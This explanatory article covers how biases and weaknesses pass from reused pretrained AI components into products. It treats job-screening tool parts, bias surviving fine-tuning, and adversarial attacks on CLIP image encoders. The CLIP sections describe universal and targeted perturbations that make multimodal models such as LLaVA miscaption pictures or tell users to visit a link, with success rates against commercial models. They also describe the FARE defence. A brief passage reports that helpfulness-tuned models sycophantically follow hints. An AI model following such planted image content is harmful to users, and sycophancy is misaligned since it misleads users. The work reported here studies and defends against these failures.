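# Responsibility for safety in reused pretrained AI components

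## What a reused component is and how its behaviour enters a product

A reused AI component is one that a person or organisation has trained or built and that others put into their own systems. It might be a program that prepares text for a language model, a model that turns pictures into numbers, or a model that scores written answers. Reusing a component costs less than training a capable model from scratch, which takes data, computing power and staff that most companies do not have. But a company that reuses a component takes on the results of decisions that other people made, sometimes years earlier and for a different purpose. If the finished product treats some users badly, someone has to work out whether the fault came from the component and who should have caught it.

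*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces the outsourcing of AI development back to shared datasets such as ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and to transfer learning, a family of methods for adapting an existing model to a new task. Before that, a single organisation, often a single researcher, did everything from collecting the data to testing the model. Outsourcing accelerated after 2022, when businesses gained powerful general-purpose language models they could adapt.

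The supplier of a component is the person or organisation that releases it for others to use. The builder is the organisation that combines components into a product. Upstream means nearer to the supplier, and downstream means nearer to the finished product and its users. A component can pass through several suppliers before it reaches the builder. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries that compress, retrain or repackage well-known models and publish the results. A builder who uses one of these versions depends on at least two suppliers and may know only the nearer one.

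### The parts of a job-screening tool

A company might sell software for sorting job applications. Applicants upload a CV and scans of their certificates, and the software ranks the applicants, suggests whom to interview and writes the recruiter a short note on each person.

The CV first passes through a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that a language model processes. A common word such as "manager" may be one token, while a rare surname may be split into five or six. The supplier fixes the list of tokens in advance, usually from counts of letter sequences in a large body of text. A language model is trained only on the token numbers, not the letters, so a builder who adopts the model normally has to take its tokenizer as well.

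An encoder then turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that other models can use. In the screening tool, a small classifier takes the vector for each CV and outputs a probability that the applicant deserves an interview. The builder trained this classifier on past applications but got the encoder from an outside source. An image encoder similarly turns the scanned certificates into vectors.

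For the ranking, the tool uses an embedding model, which is an encoder whose numbers the software compares directly in order to find items with similar meaning. It computes a vector *a* for the job advertisement and a vector *c* for each CV, and sorts the CVs by a measure such as cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *c*) = (*a* · *c*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The builder has trained nothing at this step, so the supplier's numbers directly determine the order of the candidates.

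The language model that writes the recruiter's notes was trained with the help of a reward model, which scores answers. In this training, the language model produces several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the language model is adjusted to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident prose, the notes may sound confident even where the CV gives little reason for it, although the reward model is not part of the software that the recruiter runs.

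The employer who buys the tool will probably know none of this. Melina Beykou writes in *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that organisations that buy AI products have "limited or no insight into what sits beneath".

### Three routes of propagation

Propagation occurs when a bias or weakness passes from a component into a system that uses it. This can happen in three ways, depending on what the builder does with the component's weights, the internal numbers learned during training.

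A builder can install a component and run it with its weights unchanged, in which case the component is called frozen. If the component is a function *f* and the builder's own part is *g*, the product computes *g*(*f*(*x*)) for an input *x*, and the builder trains only *g*. Training *g* cannot recover information that *f* has discarded. If an image encoder gives two different certificates the same vector, no classifier working from that vector can tell them apart. But if the vector contains a bias, *g* may learn to ignore it. Embedding models in search systems are usually used this way, as are many copies of CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained in 2021 to match pictures with captions. Tokenizers are also frozen components, although they consist of a vocabulary and rules instead of weights. They have more influence than most frozen components because the language model learned entirely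 from the tokens they produced.

A builder can reuse a pretrained model by continuing to train its weights on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. This is called fine-tuning, and the pretrained model is called the base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fault in the base model may shrink, persist or change form. Text encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, have mostly entered products this way. Whether their biases survive fine-tuning is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between tasks.

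**Training on the component's outputs.** A different model learns from the scores, labels or text that the component produces. The product need not contain any of the component's weights, so someone who inspected every file in the screening tool would not find the reward model. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a base language model, then use its scores to train another model, so a preference in the base model could pass through both steps.

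Actual systems mix these. Hopkins and colleagues write that an organisation can adapt someone else's model, combine it with other models (for example by averaging their weights), or use its outputs for prediction or training. Averaging is closest to fine-tuning, since the new model's weights come directly from the existing ones. The group says its list is incomplete and adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents and a language model answers from them. The search step often relies on a frozen embedding model.

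### What would count as evidence

Suppose one test finds that the encoder in the screening tool associates nursing with women, and another finds that the tool favours women for nursing jobs. The tool's bias may have come from the encoder, but the builder also trained the classifier on past hiring decisions. If those decisions favoured women for nursing jobs, the classifier could have learned the pattern from them alone. The two tests therefore cannot establish how much of the tool's bias, if any, came from the encoder.

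Examining the finished model will rarely show which component caused a behaviour. Lego bricks keep their shape and colour when joined, but Hopkins and colleagues compare the mixing of AI components to a blended soup. They also state formally that different combinations of upstream parts and training steps can produce a final model with the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not identify its cause.

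An experiment can do better, provided that it changes the component and holds the rest fixed. Let *Y*(*C*, *R*) be the size of the fault in the product when the builder uses component *C*, where *R* stands for everything else: the other parts, the builder's data, the training settings and the test. The experimenter replaces *C* with another component *C*′, builds the product again and takes the difference:

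*Y*(*C*, *R*) − *Y*(*C*′, *R*)

Suppose the tool recommends women for nursing posts 12 percentage points more often than equally qualified men. If the gap is still 11 points with the second encoder, the choice between these two encoders accounts for one point, and the builder has reason to look at the hiring records. If the gap falls to 2 points, most of it depended on the first encoder.

The choice of substitute affects what a swap can show. An encoder from another supplier will differ in size, design and training data all at once, so a swap shows that the component made a difference without showing which of its properties did. A more informative experiment changes one property, for instance by retraining the same encoder on text in which men and women appear equally often in each occupation. Two encoders that learned from much the same web pages may have the same bias, so exchanging one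 for the other would change little even if both pass it on in full. A single pair of training runs is also weak evidence, because runs with identical settings but different random starting points can give different results.

"Holding the rest fixed" needs some care in practice. A classifier trained on one encoder's vectors cannot use another's, so the experimenter has to retrain it on the same data with the same procedure. Replacing a tokenizer means retraining the language model, which few builders could afford at full scale. Replacing a reward model means repeating the training that used its scores, from the same starting model and with the same questions.

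The experimenter also has to know what "the rest" contains. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an organisation typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows their suppliers, and seldom knows the whole chain. A fine-tuning dataset that a builder buys might share material with the base model's training data. If it does, the same bias could still enter through the fine-tuning data after the base model is replaced. Such overlaps are getting harder to check. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

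In a case study in *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues compared models built on base models that satisfied certain formal definitions of fairness with models built on base models that did not. The two groups faced different trade-offs between performance and fairness, even when the downstream developer used a different definition of fairness. This is good evidence that upstream design choices have downstream effects. It is weaker evidence about accidental biases, because a designer had chosen the fairness criteria.

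Showing that a fault came from a component does not show whether the builder could have removed it. Hopkins and colleagues define a stricter condition, dispersed control, in which an upstream change alters a product's behaviour and the downstream organisation cannot restore that behaviour by changing its own step. The two certificates with identical vectors are a simple example, provided the builder keeps that encoder and gives the classifier no other input.

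### How much reuse there is

Hugging Face, the largest public store of components, is a platform where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, but the variety in use is smaller than that total suggests. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the platform's own August report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

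Many downloads are of small, old models like those the screening tool would use. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, and 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models dated from 2022. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the model had 9.1% of the downloads in a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models. A Hugging Face listing shows 33 million downloads for one version of CLIP. The listing gives no period, but its figure of 260 million for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would fit a monthly count. Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring review that models of this general size, with hundreds of millions of weights or fewer, support search, tagging and document processing.

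Reuse of base models is also growing quickly. In the same review, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The August report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave a count of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. The count had passed 170,000 by the start of December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the platform's autumn report. Many of these derived models are conversions to another file format, with no further training.

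None of these figures measures how many products use a model. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals for small models, while a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of people with it. The figures also exclude private deployments and models that customers use over the internet without downloading them.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, approached the question by looking at companies. Starting from 36 large model providers, they used software to search Google month by month for deals and partnerships between November 2022 and October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship it found between two parties in the results, which came to over 13,000 documents. They published the map in November 2026. It contains about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 without those that appear only once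 or twice. In one entry, ByteDance uses OpenAI's language models through an intermediary, under a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and one had the wrong status.

In the company-to-company part of the map, the best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the relationships. That figure counts reported ties, not money or users. The method also affects it, because the search began with the large model companies, making coverage densest around them, and used public documents, mostly in English.

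The map also shows organisations rather than individual components, so it can show that one company supplies models to another, but not which tokenizer or encoder ended up in which product. Hugging Face appears as a single actor despite its three million models. A builder who downloads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for a screening tool signs no deal and issues no press release, so this kind of reuse, probably the most common, would leave almost no trace in the documents Cen and colleagues collected.

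## Whether bias in text encoders survives fine-tuning

A text encoder absorbs stereotypes from the web pages, books and news articles it learns from. To fine-tune the encoder into a classifier, a builder adds a small output layer and trains the two together. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that the encoder's social biases survive this training and reappear in the classifier's decisions. If the hypothesis is right, a supplier who reduces bias in one encoder also reduces it in every classifier built from it. Otherwise, the supplier's work does little, and each builder has to look for bias in their own data.

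Testing whether bias survives fine-tuning takes two measurements. Researchers measure intrinsic bias in the encoder alone, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon". They measure extrinsic bias in the classifier's decisions, for example by comparing how often it correctly identifies surgeons from women's and men's biographies. An encoder can be biased by the first measure and still produce a fair classifier if fine-tuning teaches the classifier to rely on words that carry no information about gender.

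### An optimistic result in 2020

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether reducing bias in an encoder still has an effect after further fine-tuning. They started from RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT, and fine-tuned it on one dataset while penalising bias. They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder on new data with no control for bias. For hate speech, the penalty grew with how much the prediction changed when a group name such as "Muslim" was deleted. For gender, a second classifier predicted gender from the encoder's vectors, and the encoder was trained to make those predictions less accurate. The experiments covered hate speech, toxicity, occupation prediction and coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to).

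In the simplest hate speech test, both rounds of fine-tuning used posts from the Gab Hate Corpus. Jin and colleagues scored each classifier by summing the absolute differences between its false positive rate for each group name and its overall false positive rate. The score was 21.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.0 when the bias-reducing round came first. An extra round without the penalty gave 17.7, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

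The effect was weaker when the two rounds used different data. When the first round used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the second used the Gab corpus, the score fell from 20.0 to 12.2. But an extra round without the penalty lowered it to 14.0, and the difference between 14.0 and 12.2 is smaller than the variation between runs. The toxicity classifier labeled 81.2% of presumably harmless tweets in African American English as non-toxic, up from 78.8%. In coreference, the extra round of training increased gender bias, and the penalty reversed only part of the increase.

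Controlling bias during the final fine-tuning usually worked better. It brought the score below 5 in both Gab tests, and Jin and colleagues concede that their upstream repair does not match it. The advantage of the upstream repair is that the builder can get some benefit without collecting data on users' gender or dialect, or doing any bias work at all.

### Doubts in 2022 and 2024

Steed and colleagues altered the encoder in several ways and checked whether the classifier changed with it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was identifying a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations with the pronouns removed. The second was detecting toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, they counted how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay"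 or "Muslim".

One alteration was SentDebias, which finds the direction in the encoder's vectors that corresponds to gender and subtracts it. It reduced the intrinsic bias, but after fine-tuning the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Steed and colleagues also fine-tuned a RoBERTa with random weights instead of pretrained ones. Its biases across the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary version. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis for that task, because an encoder with random weights has no stereotypes to pass on. In the Wikipedia task the correlation was lower, at 0.64, and removing the pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases.

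Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated most of these experiments with BERT and raised similar doubts. But in the unaltered RoBERTa, occupations with more intrinsic bias also tended to have more extrinsic bias (a correlation of 0.43), as did the Wikipedia identity terms (0.59). As with the job-screening tool, the classifier could have learned the same stereotypes from its own training data, so both groups used a regression to separate that effect from the encoder's intrinsic bias.

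### The regression step by step

For each occupation *y*, the regression in Baksi and colleagues' study has the form

log TPB(*y*) = β₀ + β₁ PRB(*y*) + β₂ π(*y*)

TPB is the classifier's bias. To compute it, the researchers divide the share of "she" biographies in occupation *y* that the classifier labels correctly by the same share for "he" biographies, then take the logarithm. The result is zero when the two shares are equal and negative when the classifier mislabels a larger share of "she" biographies. PRB is the encoder's bias, the difference between the log probabilities the encoder assigns to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", adjusted for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. The last variable, π, is the proportion of biographies for that occupation in the fine-tuning data that use "she".

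The coefficient β₁ gives the change in classifier bias associated with a change in encoder bias among occupations with the same π, and β₂ gives the change associated with a change in π among occupations with the same encoder bias. Under a strong form of the hypothesis, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂. For the Wikipedia task, the classifier's bias is its relative false positive rate for an identity term, the encoder's bias is the negativity of the words it predicts after the term, and π is the proportion of the term's mentions that are toxic.

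Baksi and colleagues found the opposite. The coefficient for the data was larger in both tasks. They show their coefficients only in a chart, but Steed and colleagues give the numbers for nearly the same equation, which they fitted to RoBERTa with extra terms for differences between sentence templates and encoders.

| Task | Encoders in the regression | Encoder bias (β₁) | Fine-tuning data (β₂) |
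|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | RoBERTa as released | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Occupation | All pretrained versions | −0.018 | 0.633 |
| Wikipedia toxicity | RoBERTa as released | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Wikipedia toxicity | All pretrained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 |

The two columns have different units, so they are easier to compare as effects. In the rows for all pretrained versions, a rise of ten percentage points in an occupation's proportion of "she" biographies is associated with a classifier ratio about 6.5% higher. Lowering the encoder's pronoun gap by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, is associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the Wikipedia task, a ten-point rise in the proportion of toxic mentions is associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, while a one-standard-deviation rise in the encoder's negativity towards a term is associated with a 3.7% higher rate. The encoder therefore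 had a visible effect in the Wikipedia task, though a smaller one than the proportion of toxic mentions.

The data probably mattered more in both tasks because fine-tuning directly trains a classifier to match the labels. If few of the surgeons in the data are women, any word that suggests a woman becomes evidence against "surgeon", whatever bias the encoder started with. The occupation results also look like the effect of a common cause. When Steed and colleagues left π out of the equation for the released RoBERTa, β₁ was 0.043 and the equation explained 3% of the variation. When they included π, β₁ became negative and the equation explained half of the variation.

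In the Wikipedia task, adding the proportion of toxic mentions barely changed β₁, from 0.57 to 0.59, so the encoder contributed something that this proportion did not capture. One likely reason is that identity terms are rare in the comments, so fine-tuning gives the model few examples of "gay" in an ordinary sentence and leaves much of what it learned from the web in place. The intrinsic test is also closer to the task here, since negative words about a group resemble toxicity, whereas in the occupation task it measures associations with pronouns that the classifier never sees.

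The study by Steed and colleagues is known for its scepticism, but it also contains one of the clearest cases of transfer. To test the encoder's role more directly, they removed every comment containing an identity term from the fine-tuning data. A model without pretraining then lost its usual pattern of bias (its correlation with the original was 0.09), but pretrained RoBERTa kept it almost entirely (0.93). RoBERTa classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. It could not have learned this from the fine-tuning data, so the bias must have come from pretraining.

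Using equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies may not remove the bias, even though the regression's β₂ of 0.633 might suggest it would. When Steed and colleagues balanced the data, the biases of pretrained RoBERTa hardly changed. Pronoun counts only roughly measure what a model learns from the biographies. Baksi and colleagues had more success when they deleted from the biographies the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's vectors. This reduced bias in every occupation for the ordinary pretrained BERT. The regression also rests on only 28 occupations, however many versions of the encoder the researchers add.

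### How both results can hold

The optimistic and sceptical experiments changed the encoder in different ways. Jin and colleagues retrained all its weights on a related task so that group names had less influence on a prediction. They also found that this influence grew back more slowly in the second round of training because the early steps affected it less. SentDebias removes a direction from the vectors without teaching the encoder a different way to do the task. If the vectors still encode gender in other ways, further training can recover it.

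Jin and colleagues reported the size of the bias, while Steed and colleagues relied heavily on correlations between the biases before and after a change. A correlation stays at 1 if every bias shrinks by half, so it can miss a partial improvement, although Steed and colleagues' surgeon figure does show a large gap remaining. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, found that the most common upstream fairness measure does not predict bias downstream, and traced many contradictory results in the field to small differences in metrics.

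The task and the amount of fine-tuning also matter. Jin and colleagues' clearest success was in hate speech, where the Gab corpus has about 27,000 posts. The strongest negative result comes from occupation prediction with hundreds of thousands of biographies, which give fine-tuning far more opportunity to replace what the encoder learned in pretraining. The most similar tasks in the two studies are hate speech and toxicity, and the encoder had some influence on both.

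A builder who freezes the encoder to protect an upstream repair can increase bias, as happened in two of the three transfers Jin and colleagues tested. They suggest that a frozen encoder leaves the classifier less able to learn the task, so it relies on simple cues such as group names. In the toxicity transfer, freezing cut overall accuracy from 91% to 83%. A frozen embedding model in a search engine is a different case because it may have no trained classifier after it.

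### Tests on current language models

Builders now often adapt a language model by prompting, which means writing instructions and examples into its input. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so there is no fine-tuning data to override what the model learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Falcon models on sentences that mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, which either clearly referred to one occupation or could refer to either. They measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Unlike most earlier work, they used the same measure for the model's plain text continuation and its answers to a prompt.

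The two sets of biases had correlations of at least 0.94 in every model. Changing the examples in the prompt left the correlation for Llama 3 8B at 0.90 or higher. The size of the bias was less stable. In Llama 3 70B, the average fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under prompting. Part of the correlation follows from the design, since both tests used the same sentences and the same model weights, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. Still, the result shows that a builder who only writes prompts should expect the model's biases to persist. Prompts written to reduce bias worked in only some models.

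They also compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The correlations were 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, and Mistral's average bias fell only from 40.9% to 34.1%. This is consistent with the earlier results. Instruction data covers many subjects and has little to do with which occupations go with which pronoun, so fine-tuning on it is less likely to overwrite the association than fine-tuning on a large set of biographies.

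Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the bias in language models directly instead of relying on correlations. They took versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi with 2 to 8 billion weights and trained them on questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, until "women" and "men" were about equally likely answers. In Llama, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then built classifiers from the original and retrained models to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal records written out as text.

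After fine-tuning, the repaired models did better on 23 of 27 comparisons (three fairness measures on three datasets for three models). With the language model frozen and a simple classifier on top, they did better on 24. The improvements after fine-tuning were statistically significant for differences between men and women in positive predictions (p = 0.019) and error rates (p = 0.019), but not in accuracy (p = 0.089). Llama got worse on two of the three measures in the credit data, where its difference in positive predictions rose from 5.0 to 11.8 percentage points.

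These tests measure how often fairness improved, not by how much. Llama's intrinsic gap fell by almost 90%, but when the fine-tuned classifier predicted who earned over $50,000, the difference between men and women only fell from 30.8 to 30.3 points, because the classifier learned the gender disparity in the income records. The effect of an upstream repair can survive fine-tuning in current models, and more often than not it helps, contrary to the 2022 conclusion. That conclusion still largely holds for the size of the effect in classifiers with plenty of labelled data. Arzaghi and colleagues got their most consistent gains by combining the repaired model with training data in which they had duplicated each record with the gender switched. Steed and colleagues had similarly advised work on the data at both stages.

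Other recent work suggests that some biases survive fine-tuning better than others. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked harmless preferences, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly, through the training stages of the open model Olmo 3. Preferences that survived a change of wording appeared on 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Preferences that depended on the exact wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Further fine-tuning for variety reduced the wording-dependent preferences by 10.3 points and the stable ones by 4.5. Social stereotypes may behave differently, but the result may help explain why some biases outlast training that removes others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes similar persistence in reward models.

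Later training can also introduce a bias that the base model barely had. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models, except for one Qwen model, almost never changed an answer to follow a hint in the question, while the versions trained to be helpful did so much more often. The same can happen with social bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in the base models, so a builder of a job-screening tool who tested only the base model would have missed most of this bias.

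## A shared weakness in CLIP image encoders

Fine-tuning gives a builder some chance to overwrite what a text encoder learned earlier, but image encoders often get no such training. To let a language model answer questions about pictures, a builder can connect it to a frozen copy of CLIP. Many products then contain the same image encoder, and someone who finds a way to make it fail may be able to use that method against all of them.

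### How CLIP connects images and text

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on about 400 million captioned pictures (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, *Robust CLIP*, 2024). Both encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries, so software can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

Training works on batches of picture–caption pairs. For each picture, the training program computes the similarity to every caption in the batch, then adjusts the encoders so that the picture's own caption scores higher than the rest. If *s*ⱼₖ is the similarity between picture *j* and caption *k*, the loss for picture *j* is

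−log [ exp(*s*ⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ⱼₖ/τ) ]

The fraction behaves like a probability that picture *j* belongs with caption *j*. CLIP also learns τ, which sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the fraction. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of two others. The fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5, the fraction becomes 0.96 and the loss drops to 0.04. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

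A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples. The software writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a passport" and "a photo of a diploma", and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

CLIP's image encoder can also supply a language model with information about a picture. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the encoder divides the picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for its tokens, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. For a picture *I* and a question *T*, the answer is

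*L*(*M*(*f*(*I*)), *T*)

where *f* is the image encoder, *M* the connecting layer and *L* the language model. LLaVA's developers trained *M* and *L* but kept *f* frozen. The language model has no other information about the picture. OpenFlamingo, another open model, combines the same OpenAI encoder with a different language model.

### What an adversarial perturbation does

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to cause a wrong output. A digital picture stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually limit how far any value may move. A limit of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4 steps, which people rarely notice. But an encoder combines the effects of many thousands of these changes. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out, but if they all push the encoder's output vector in the same direction, they can move it a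 long way.

The language model then writes a fluent answer that does not match the user's picture. In an example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA described a photograph as a busy city street. After an imperceptible change to the photograph, the model told the user to visit a web link. Anyone could post an altered picture online and wait for people to ask an AI product about it, without having access to the product.

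The damage an attacker can do depends on what they know. If a product uses a public encoder, the attacker can download the same weights and tailor a perturbation to them. An attacker who does not know which encoder the product uses has to rely on transfer, meaning that a perturbation made with one model also works on another. Most perturbations work only on the picture they were made for, but a universal perturbation works on almost any picture, so an attacker needs to make it only once.

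### One perturbation and thirteen models

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested how widely a single universal perturbation could transfer. They made the perturbation using 64 public CLIP-type encoders, allowing changes of up to 12/255. They then added it to every test picture and measured the effect on nine other CLIP-type encoders and on four models that combine such an encoder with a language model.

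Their "success rate" is the relative loss of performance:

(clean score − attacked score) / clean score

The success rate is the share of its original accuracy that a classifier loses, not the share of pictures it gets wrong. A classifier that falls from 80% correct to 20% correct has lost 60 of its 80 points, so the success rate is 75%. Across the nine encoders and eight classification datasets, the success rate averaged 75.6%. It ranged from 57.1% on STL-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, which contains very small pictures in 100 categories. The best earlier universal perturbation in the comparison averaged 51.6%.

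For the four larger models, Huang and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr, which rises as a caption shares more distinctive phrases with human-written captions. They measured question answering by accuracy. OK-VQA contains questions that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

| Model | Image encoder | Loss on COCO captions | Loss on OK-VQA | Loss on VizWiz |
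|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI CLIP | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

The perturbation had been optimised only against encoders, without any language model, yet it damaged all four systems. This is good evidence that a weakness in the image encoder can propagate into a finished model. How much propagates varies a great deal. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of encoder, but BLIP2 lost more than twice as much on captions and about 17 times as much on VizWiz. The two models have different connecting layers and language models, and they process pictures at different sizes. Huang and colleagues also had to stretch the perturbation further for MiniGPT-4, which may have weakened it. The table doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed,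 but it does show that a product's losses can't be predicted from its encoder alone.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker chose a target description. When the target was "a great white shark flying over a bridge," LLaVA captioned a picture of a city at night "A shark is flying over a city." Across ten such targets, the nine encoders matched an average of 80.4% of test pictures to the attacker's description instead of the correct category.

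None of the nine test encoders was among the 64 that Huang and colleagues used to make the perturbation. However, each of the four from groups other than OpenAI shared its training method and dataset with at least one of the 64. The five OpenAI encoders are a harder test because none of the 64 was trained on OpenAI's private dataset, although many have the same internal design. The new perturbation outperformed the earlier ones on all nine, so the weakness extends beyond encoders that share a training method and dataset.

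Using more CLIP encoders to make the perturbation strengthened the attack. The average loss was 48.4% with one encoder, 69.2% with 16 and 73.6% with 32. An attacker therefore benefits from the many CLIP variants that suppliers have published, including ones that no product uses.

Huang and colleagues suspect that similar training data helps explain the shared weakness. Their perturbations looked to people like faint buildings, but one made with encoders trained on satellite images resembled a satellite image. The encoders interpreted the patterns differently from people. OpenAI's largest test encoder classified 30.7% of the altered pictures from a dataset of places as a cheese factory. The link to training data remains a hypothesis because the web-scale datasets are too large and too poorly documented to check directly.

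### Limits on transfer between encoders

Perturbations transfer less well when the attacked encoder is less like the one used to make them. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made with convolutional encoders, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, worked poorly on vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of squares. Perturbations made with vision transformers transferred better to convolutional encoders.

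In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested current combinations of image encoder and language model. They used a CLIP encoder of the type LLaVA uses to make a separate perturbation for each picture. A language model judged that the best earlier method successfully attacked 46.0% of LLaVA's captions, but only 31.4% of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 31.6% of those from InternVL3, which both have different encoders. A new method raised the three figures to 55.4%, 39.0% and 41.2%, leaving a similar gap. These figures are shares of captions, so they are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' relative losses.

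Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to models relying on different areas of a picture. They ranked the squares of each picture by importance to each model and compared the top fifths. The overlap between CLIP and SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google, was 0.156, where 1 means identical choices. Choosing a fifth of the squares at random for each model would give about 0.11. The overlap between CLIP and LLaVA was only 0.112, although LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. These differences may make attacks harder to transfer between models, but the measurements do not explain why LLaVA was the easiest of the three to attack.

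Attacks can still succeed against a dissimilar encoder, even though they transfer to it less well. Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders together and varied the input during the attack, which spoiled 80.0% of captions from GPT-4o, 66.8% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% from GPT-5.4. The result shows that attackers can use public encoders to prepare attacks on products whose parts they cannot inspect. It does not show that these models contain CLIP, because OpenAI and Google keep their internal design private.

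Even encoders with the same design can differ in how easily they fail. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, made patches that a person can wear in front of an infrared camera. The patches caused OpenAI's encoder to misidentify the person in 94.3% of test images, compared with 34.3% for a Meta-CLIP encoder of the same size and design. Infrared images are unlike most of the photographs these encoders were trained on, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pictures. A builder who assumes that all CLIP-type encoders are equally weak could miss a safer one.

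### Repairing the encoder without retraining the product

A supplier can make an encoder more resistant through adversarial training, or training on perturbed inputs. But the connecting layer and language model were trained to work with the original encoder's vectors. If the new encoder gives an ordinary photograph a very different vector, the rest of the product will misinterpret the photograph.

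An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to assign perturbed pictures to the right categories in ImageNet. This can distort the vectors for anything outside those categories. It also considers only a vector's direction, whereas models such as LLaVA use its length as well. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE, short for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings, to avoid both problems. For a picture *x*, its loss is

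*L*(φ, *x*) = max ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*)‖², over all pictures *z* with ‖*z* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one, which starts as a copy. The condition on the right keeps every colour value in *z* within ε of the corresponding value in *x*. Within this limit, the training program searches for the altered picture whose vector from φ is furthest from the clean picture's vector from φ₀. It then adjusts φ to bring the two vectors closer together. The method needs no captions or category labels.

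The same loss explains why the new encoder can replace the old one directly. Because *z* can be the unaltered picture *x* itself, the squared distance between the new and old vectors for *x* cannot be larger than the loss. As the loss shrinks, the rest of the product receives almost the same numbers as before for ordinary pictures, and similar numbers for perturbed ones.

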